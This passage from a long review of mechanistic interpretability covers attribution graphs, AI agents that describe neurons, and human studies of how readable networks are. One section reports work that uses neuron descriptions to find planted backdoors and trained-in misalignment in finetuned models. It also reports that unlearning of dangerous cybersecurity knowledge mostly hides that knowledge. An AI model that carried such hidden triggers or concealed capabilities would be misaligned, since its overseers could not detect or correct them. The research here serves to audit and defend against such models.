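The most influential feature for the answer "18" seemed suited to the task in its text examples, where it was active just before the larger years in passages full of dates. But its measured effect was to strongly promote years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would support "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the start year was 11, which makes it look more like an entry in a lookup table than part of a general comparison. A third, which ranked 14th of 137, promoted small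 numbers and suppressed large ones, the opposite of what the task requires.

The measured effects of these features are much patchier than their text examples suggest, and Goodfire doesn't know why. Someone who named the features from those examples alone could draw a neat diagram of general "greater than" features. Choosing features from a single sentence may have brought in some that a larger set of sentences would have filtered out. The calculation also considers each feature in isolation, although features may work together in the full model. The researchers report no interventions on these features, so it is unclear how much of the patchiness comes from GPT-2 and how much from the transcoder.

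A joint report from several organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. According to the report, transcoders can "shatter" a smooth geometric structure because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape.

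The report also calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts about states and capitals in general. To find a general algorithm, researchers have to work out what the model's computations on many related prompts have in common.

### Tracing circuits outside the large laboratories

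Only Anthropic can look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but anyone can now try the method on smaller models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library that produces an attribution graph from a single prompt. Users can click on features to see text examples, group them into supernodes, and then change their activations to test the result. The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Google's small Gemma-2 2B model runs on the free version of Google Colab. People who don't write code can use the website Neuronpedia, which has more than 7,000 graphs according to the joint report.

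Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma. They found Texas features in the graph for Dallas and a California feature in the graph for Oakland. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. These interventions are strong, like the ones on Haiku, but getting the same result in another company's model makes it less likely that the intermediate step is specific to Haiku.

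The library requires transcoders for the model being studied. Hanna and colleagues provide them for several open models, but for any other model someone has to train them first. Researchers still name the features and build the supernodes largely by hand, and combining the graphs from many prompts into one account of a task is still an open problem.

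## The Colorado neuron: AI agents that describe neurons one by one

An automatic tool had labelled one neuron in a language model a polysemantic comma neuron, but closer study linked it to Colorado. Both labels could fit the same passages, because writers usually put a comma between a city and its state, as in "Boulder, Colorado". A tool will report a comma if it considers only the token where the neuron fires, but it may identify the state if it also considers the next word.

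Cammarata describes an error of this kind with a neuron for the Titanic. A tool listed several unrelated functions for the neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the text that came before as context.

Researchers can correct a label by reading more of the surrounding text or by running experiments. If the Colorado label is right, the neuron should activate on new passages about Colorado but not on a shopping list full of commas. Researchers can also trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire used AI agents to run such tests on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

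### A gate and two signs

A neuron in InceptionV1 computes one weighted sum and applies ReLU. Qwen's neurons are of a newer type called SwiGLU. Each computes two weighted sums, a gate g and an "up" value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The gate therefore controls how much of u gets through, as these invented values show:

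| Gate g | Up value u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The neuron activates strongly only when its gate is open, and the sign of the activation then depends on u. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. The two signs can have different functions. Cammarata calls them the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

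### Removing the weakest activations

If every neuron contributed a little to every token, short descriptions would miss most of what neurons do. Tigges and colleagues tested whether neurons work this way by removing weak activations. Their model is a mixture of experts, whose MLP layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. An additional "shared" expert processes every token.

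The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, that rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

One ability can be seriously damaged even when prediction changes little on average. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the kind in the last row of the table. If reasoning depends on these, some activations are important even though they hardly affect average prediction.

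The researchers also left the shared expert untouched, which makes the model look sparser than it is. inneratom-ai calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12% for the same rise in loss. Even with this correction, most activations are dispensable on any one token.

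Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They also found that they could describe stronger activations more precisely, so the descriptions work best when the neuron has the most influence.

### Grouping activations into modes

Even a neuron's strong activations may come from texts with little in common. Tigges and colleagues therefore classify the activations mainly by the computation the neuron takes part in, and treat similarity between the texts as secondary. They trace the earlier neurons that drive an activation and the later neurons that use it, which gives a small "subcircuit" around the neuron. They group similar subcircuits into "modes".

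The choice matters for some neurons. The "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has two meanings if judged by the subjects that activate it but only one if judged by what it contributes to the answer.

Most neurons in the study had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. One example in the paper is a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado mode". Colorado has plenty of tornadoes, so people might disagree about whether this neuron covers one topic or two.

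Grouping by circuit avoids some of these arguments about words. It also measures whether the same inputs drive a neuron in each of its cases, a point on which superposition and recursive generalization differ. But the number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one, and a neuron with a single mode may still respond to subjects most people would call unrelated. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

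### Can another model use the description?

After experimenting on a neuron, an agent describes it in ordinary language. To test the description, Tigges and colleagues gave it to a separate judge model and set that model three tasks.

In the detection task, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire anywhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This was an easy test because random text is rarely about Colorado. A vague description such as "places in the American West" might score nearly as well. Passages about Wyoming or Utah would make a harder test.

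The 95% also means less if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire in fewer than 2% of the passages it flagged.

Simulation is more demanding. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these predictions could repair. The score is

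R = (damage the simulation repairs) / (most damage that could be repaired)

and it came to 73% for strong activations. The denominator can be smaller than the total damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 100 units and at most 80 could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean repairing about 58. A description that is too broad should do badly here, because the judge would predict activity on tokens where the neuron is silent.

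For the third task, input synthesis, the judge wrote new text to excite the neuron. Its text produced stronger activations than anything the researchers had observed in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The task resembles feature visualization, except that a description guides the search and the result is text. Strong activations are good evidence that the label isn't badly wrong, since a judge who thought the neuron responded to commas would presumably write a lot of commas and fail to excite it as much. But like feature visualization, the task shows what is enough to excite a neuron, not what else might, so a judge writing about Colorado might never discover the tornado mode.

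### From 1.7% to 90%

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of another language model. Cammarata had started the project at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict activations on other text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real values. According to Cammarata, about 1.7% of neurons were found to be interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

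The results from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) were just as discouraging. Cammarata reports that the median neuron in its small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. By contrast, his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggests that most neurons are readable:

| Model | Unit judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model in OpenAI's 2023 project | Neuron | About 1.7% interpretable |
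| Anthropic's one-layer model, 2023 | Neuron | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One pole of a neuron | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

These figures don't show that neurons became fifty times easier to read, because the tools also improved and the models differ greatly in size and design. A one-layer model, for example, has to do all its MLP computation in a single step. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the 2023 method on Qwen and the 2026 agents on the older models.

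Counting poles instead of neurons makes the new figure higher. A neuron that detects Colorado when its activation is positive and chess openings when it is negative would count as two poles with one main job each, but many people would call the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs might still be unrelated.

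The number of jobs a neuron appears to have also depends on whether weak activations are counted. The Titanic neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and the steam engines of the time. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata says that including weak activations tends to add related jobs rather than make a neuron unreadable. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This figure can't replace the 90%, because a neuron can have several jobs without being an arbitrary mixture. He regards any single score as a rough guide and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

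### What a neuron writes

Most automatic descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap also examined the vector w through which it writes to the residual stream. The existing automatic description of the John neuron doesn't mention the name "John". The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so it helps produce "John" by adding −w.

The output side should be tidier, because many different inputs can open the neuron's gate, but the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of one fixed vector.

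Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to turn that vector into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number at one stage of a computation affects each number at a later stage. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the average to turn a vector inside the model into a list of likely tokens.

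Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions give very noisy results that distort the average. Their improved version of the lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. Shone and Dunlap used the lens to judge what a neuron writes, so their finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer depends partly on how well the lens works. A lens designed to find words may also miss contributions that don't correspond to any word.

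The two researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This makes labels much more useful, because a person can follow a contribution through the model without reinterpreting it at every layer. They also found that many neurons are involved when a model recalls a fact, but most of them represent concepts related to that fact, so a person may be able to read the fact from these neurons even when no single one contains it.

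### Finding behaviour that someone has hidden

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models using their descriptions, their J-lens readings and the passages that activated them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

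The researchers also compared models before and after finetuning, a further round of training on more specific data. They used models deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits. The researchers located the neurons behind the new behaviour by comparing each neuron with its earlier version. Finetuning had mostly repurposed functions that the neurons had learned in their original training.

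They then examined models that others had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seemed to work much like backdoors.

This is the best evidence so far that neuron descriptions are useful, because they helped an auditor find behaviour that ordinary prompts might not reveal. But the conditions were favourable, because the flaws were planted and the auditor could compare each model with a version without them. No such version exists when a flaw arises during a model's original training.

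### A smaller share of a larger number

Goodfire measured sparsity on only one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many of the strongest activations it had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

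In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, a family from Google, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose steeply. The other families followed the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
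| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

No one can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, but explaining a particular answer doesn't require that many. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question with 257 neurons. The larger number is what it takes to preserve the model's predictions in general, including grammar, formatting and everything else that goes into a token. It is a good measure of how much remains after a researcher has explained the part that seems interesting.

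inneratom-ai also raised a doubt about mixtures of experts. Their neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them, and the router may already have sorted those tokens into similar groups. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The study didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

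### Why neurons might avoid superposition

Linsefors expects little superposition in MLP neurons, even in models close to full capacity, partly because it would cause noise and because the residual stream needs compression more. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the resulting errors, but Linsefors thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites VPD, a method published by Goodfire for breaking a model's MLP weights into working parts. VPD found fewer active parts than neurons, but one would expect more parts than neurons if the neurons were heavily compressed.

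The last reason is the only one based on measurements of a trained language model, and it depends on VPD finding all the parts. The others would be more convincing with figures for how much noise a real model can tolerate.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but the findings on recall suggest how each neuron could still have a clear meaning. If a model recalls a fact through several neurons that each represent a related concept, the same neurons can help recall many facts. For example, there are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from 100. This would be ordinary composition, like recognizing a car from the properties "metallic" and "has wheels".

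Researchers at Anthropic have continued to take the opposite view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on context. They also explain that good labels might not be enough, because neurons are connected through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Two units that never act together on real text can therefore still have a large weight between them, which a person reading the weights could mistake for part of a circuit. Linsefors also expects compression in the residual stream, so this problem would remain even if the neurons were monosemantic.

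### Does predicting a neuron explain it?

The description "fires on text about Colorado" can predict a neuron's activity well without explaining how the model recognizes Colorado or what it does with the information. The subcircuits explain some of this by connecting the neuron to its inputs and to later neurons. But the simulation test only measures the damage from removing one neuron and how much of that damage a description can repair. A test equivalent to the hand-written curve detectors would replace a whole group of neurons with simulations at once and check whether the model still worked, since errors that are harmless in one neuron might add up quickly.

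The pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) proposes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such explanations should tell us more than we could learn by reading the prompt. The Colorado description often fails this test, since anyone can see that a passage is about Colorado. It would be informative if the neuron fired on a passage that didn't seem to be about Colorado. testingthewaters also asks which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and puzzles whose rules the model must learn from the prompt. People who study models for safety reasons care most about unusual inputs like these, and descriptions based on ordinary text may not hold for such inputs.

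Another risk is that the methods would produce convincing results on almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, which helps show whether neurons are special. But a random direction in a trained model still carries some of what the model has learned. Running the same agents on an untrained model would test how easily they produce a convincing description when there is nothing to find.

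The critics of Cammarata's essay were concerned with this gap between describing parts and understanding the whole. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The measurements in Goodfire's technical paper, published three weeks later, partly answer the first criticism, at least for one model. Potts's other point still stands, because someone with accurate labels for all the neurons would still have to work out how thousands of them combine.

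This is also why Jacob Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% doesn't directly contradict the 90% figure. Cammarata's number is the share of neuron poles with a main job that his team could identify, while Hilton's is how much of the best models researchers understand overall. Hilton also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. That is a fair concern if readers take "90% have one main job" to mean that researchers understand 90% of a model.

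### Work left for people

AI agents can describe far more neurons than people could, and their descriptions are not obviously worse. In 2024, researchers automatically described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These descriptions averaged 0.61 on the researchers' automated measure, compared with 0.55 for a set that people had written. But the measure scores descriptions by how well they predict activations, and it may miss a mistake that affects both the description and the test.

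The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, each time asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it called itself a smallpox virus. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled all the replies, and according to the site, no human has checked the labels. The results are also not completely stable. Of 580 clear cases repeated under three different computing arrangements, 536 gave the same result. The experiment used only one question, so a neuron that produces a strange identity may do something different in ordinary use.

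People can check a random sample of these labels, but checking the procedure for errors is probably a better use of their time. It took a person to notice that the tool for the Titanic neuron never checked the next word. People also have to choose the hard counterexamples, decide which weak activations matter, and judge whether two uses of a neuron are related. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

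## Testing how well people read a network

The labelling study that inneratom-ai plans could show whether people agree about what a neuron does, but people can agree on a wrong label. Other researchers have set tasks with right and wrong answers, asking people to predict which image activates a unit, recover a rule hidden in a network, or solve chess problems using concepts taken from a network. None of these tasks measures how completely a person can explain an ordinary trained network, because nobody has a full explanation to compare the person's answer with.

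### Which picture excites the unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it least, then guessed which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were feature visualizations in some trials and ordinary photographs in others, and some trials had no reference images.

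The ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with feature visualizations. With no references, they did little better than guessing. They were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91% against 72%. Photographs had an advantage because the test pictures were also photographs, but researchers usually want to know how a network responds to photographs anyway.

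People who knew about feature visualization or convolutional networks did not do significantly better than laypeople. With 23 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Matching pictures also requires no knowledge of how networks work, so the result is little evidence about whether expertise helps people trace a circuit.

A harder task asks what causes the response. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, had people predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% with no aid, and simpler aids helped about as much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the value of an explanation as

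utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

By this measure, feature visualizations added roughly 30 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' first task but only 8 in the covering task, which tests something closer to what a circuit researcher needs to know.

### Older and newer image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-choice task to compare nine image models. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They picked units at random from many layers and showed each one to 30 people.

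With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on InceptionV1, though most differences between models were not statistically significant.

Those scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least. For two models, the researchers also chose test photographs from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. Even this small change reduced accuracy sharply, and people using feature visualizations did little better than chance. Someone who can recognise the photographs that activate a unit most may therefore have little idea how it responds to others.

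The study is good evidence against the general claim that newer architectures are easier to read. It is weaker evidence against Cammarata's claim that newer components made InceptionV1's last layer readable, because the nine models differ in many ways besides architecture. The study also measures readability differently than Cammarata did. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could score well in the two-choice task if the reference images showed both, and a neuron with one clear meaning could score badly if online workers didn't see what its pictures had in common. Running the same test on the original and retrained versions of InceptionV1 would be a fairer comparison.

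The two-choice task also has a flaw, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. A participant can find the right answer by noticing that the other photograph resembles the images that excite the unit least. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly exciting references with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

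Subtracting each model's baseline reverses one of the 2023 rankings. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. Three participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues had already said that the least exciting images were important to their choices.

### Where does it fire, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two other tasks. In one, people study a feature's example images and click where they think the feature will fire in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features from the end of six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

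They score each click against a heatmap that estimates where the feature fires. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If the average is higher than 70% of the pixels and a click lands on a pixel higher than 85% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. Someone clicking at random would average 0.75 − m/2, where m is the share of pixels below the average. That is 0.4 in this example, so the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance isn't quite right.

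| Model | Training | Click score (out of 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

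People found the features of ViT-B easier to read than those of the four general-purpose models of similar size. They were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately and agreed least about what the features were, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

Features that fire in a small area were easier to read. Across the six models, concentration and click score had a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure concentration and to score the clicks. But people also agreed more about what concentrated features were, and the measure of agreement doesn't use heatmaps.

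Colin and colleagues conclude that more capable models don't have to be harder to read, since neither measure correlated significantly with performance. Six models are too few to support this, because only a very strong correlation would have reached significance. Most of the correlations with classification and segmentation accuracy were negative. The study also tested autoencoder features, so we can't infer from it how easily people could read the same models' neurons.

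Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automatic version of the two-choice task, though a program might exploit the same shortcut as people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts an automatic score from language models to vision and checks it in a user study. Another reason for caution is that the usual measures of autoencoder features' readability did not correlate with this score or with one another.

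### Recovering a hidden rule

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, was concerned that people in the field mostly chose problems their methods could already solve. In February 2023, Casper trained two small networks on secret labelling rules and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 and 1, and gave the right label for 95.58% of test images. Casper also supplied a hint, an image of a handwritten "1". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe how they found the answer:

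1. The network chooses between two outputs, so only the difference between their scores matters. They subtracted one output's weights from the other's to see how each of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer affects the choice.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the 200 activations for each image to two numbers. On a plot, the images formed a V. Those in class 0 were at the corner and those in class 1 were along the two arms.
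3. They made feature visualizations of all 200 neurons. Many showed either a "1" or its negative, with light and dark reversed. Each kind of neuron was responsible for one arm of the V.
4. They added the hint image to the plot, and it landed at the far end of one arm. The digit at the end of the other arm was an ordinary "0" and led nowhere. They then tried the negative of the hint, which matched that arm.
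5. By trial and error, they found a formula that separated the classes. It multiplies each pixel of an image by the matching pixel of the hint minus 0.5, then adds up the results. A middling total means class 0, and a high or low one means class 1.

This formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Casper's actual rule used the distance between an image x and the hint h, which is the sum of the differences between their pixels. Images at a medium distance were in class 0, and those nearer or further away were in class 1. The two rules look different but are almost the same. If every pixel of the hint is either 0 or 1, then

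Σ|xᵢ − hᵢ| = Σhᵢ − 2 Σxᵢ(hᵢ − 0.5)

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so the distance depends only on the sum that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found. For example, if a hint has pixels 1 and 0 and an image has pixels 0.8 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × (0.4 − 0.15) = 0.5. The match is approximate for real digits because they have some grey pixels.

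The solvers then tested their explanation of the mechanism by removing neurons. They tried setting the neurons to zero, but the detectors for the negative "1" are normally below zero when they detect nothing, so raising them to zero put almost every image in class 1. They instead set each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset. Removing the 31 detectors for the negative "1" reduced performance to chance on images that resembled it, but barely affected images that resembled the "1". Removing the 48 detectors for the "1" had the opposite effect.

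The last test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another image that is equivalent according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. Doing this for all 200 neurons at once left 93–94% of the labels unchanged.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win but regretted giving the hint, because one person had used it to find the rule by playing with the model without looking inside. Recovering a hidden rule doesn't prove that someone has read the network, so the intervention tests are essential. The challenges were still hard. Several other people told Casper they had got stuck, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who describe themselves as somewhat experienced, spent about 24 working hours on each.

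### A network that never learned the rule

The second challenge used a one-layer transformer that classified pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Casper's rule combined several inequalities with a repeating pattern. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had mostly memorised the shapes the two classes make on a grid of all the pairs. Two directions in its residual stream acted as filters, and the network output 1 when a pair passed both. When they tested this explanation with causal scrubbing, the network still labelled 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% normally.

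They did not recover Casper's rule, and argued that nobody could realistically read it from the weights because the network hadn't learned it. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" but still wanted to know why the network, which had learned the repeating pattern so well, made mistakes only near curved boundaries between the classes.

The missing rule and the unexplained mistakes are different kinds of gap. A correct account of a network can't include a rule the network doesn't use, but a complete account should explain the network's mistakes, since they are part of its behaviour. Casper also thought the result should lower expectations of learning useful things about the world by reading networks. If networks often interpolate between memorised examples, a person could understand the mechanism well and still learn no general rule from it.

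### Networks with an answer key

A compiled network avoids this problem because its creator chooses the algorithm as well as the task. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a tool that converts a readable program into the weights of a transformer. A learner could try to work out the program from the weights alone, then compare the answer with the original. Researchers can test their tools in the same way.

Compiled weights are probably much easier to read than trained ones. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs did the same thing as the originals. They attribute this success to the simple form of the compiled weights. Compiled networks suit a first exercise, but they don't prepare a learner for the clutter of trained weights,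 and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

Alejandro Acelas built three practice challenges around trained transformers instead. Each transformer learned an algorithmic task, and a website automatically scores solutions on data that solvers haven't seen. Acelas wanted to give learners clear feedback on whether they had discovered anything, which many ways of practising lack. As with Casper's first challenge, solvers could still score highly by guessing the task without understanding the network.

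Planting a fault in a larger model creates a test with a known answer. Casper and colleagues put 12 trojans into ImageNet classifiers. Each trojan makes the classifier misbehave when given a particular trigger. They asked people to identify the triggers from images made by various interpretability methods. With the best method, people chose correctly from eight options 49% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. This task is closer to practical use than predicting a unit's response, although people only had to recognise the trigger, not repair the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring repair separately, by how much an explanation raises the chance that a person fixes an error.

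### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In the tests so far, people tried to describe or predict a network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to use the knowledge in a network. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

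The researchers represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives, and looked for a v with as few large components as possible that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t. Here z⁺ is the list of activations along the preferred line and z⁻ the list along a worse one. They then looked for other positions that satisfied the same condition and turned them into puzzles.

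To test which concepts were teachable, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. They also kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, because this suggested the ideas might be new to people.

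Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
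| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but one accounted for nearly half of the gain. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the rises and falls imply at least 0.3 when it is calculated across the 13 concepts. With the larger error, the gain would probably still be statistically significant, but less clearly. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because of its small sample.

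The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as looking for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely in players who already look for such moves routinely. They had controlled for general learning in the earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether the players learned these particular concepts or just became better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

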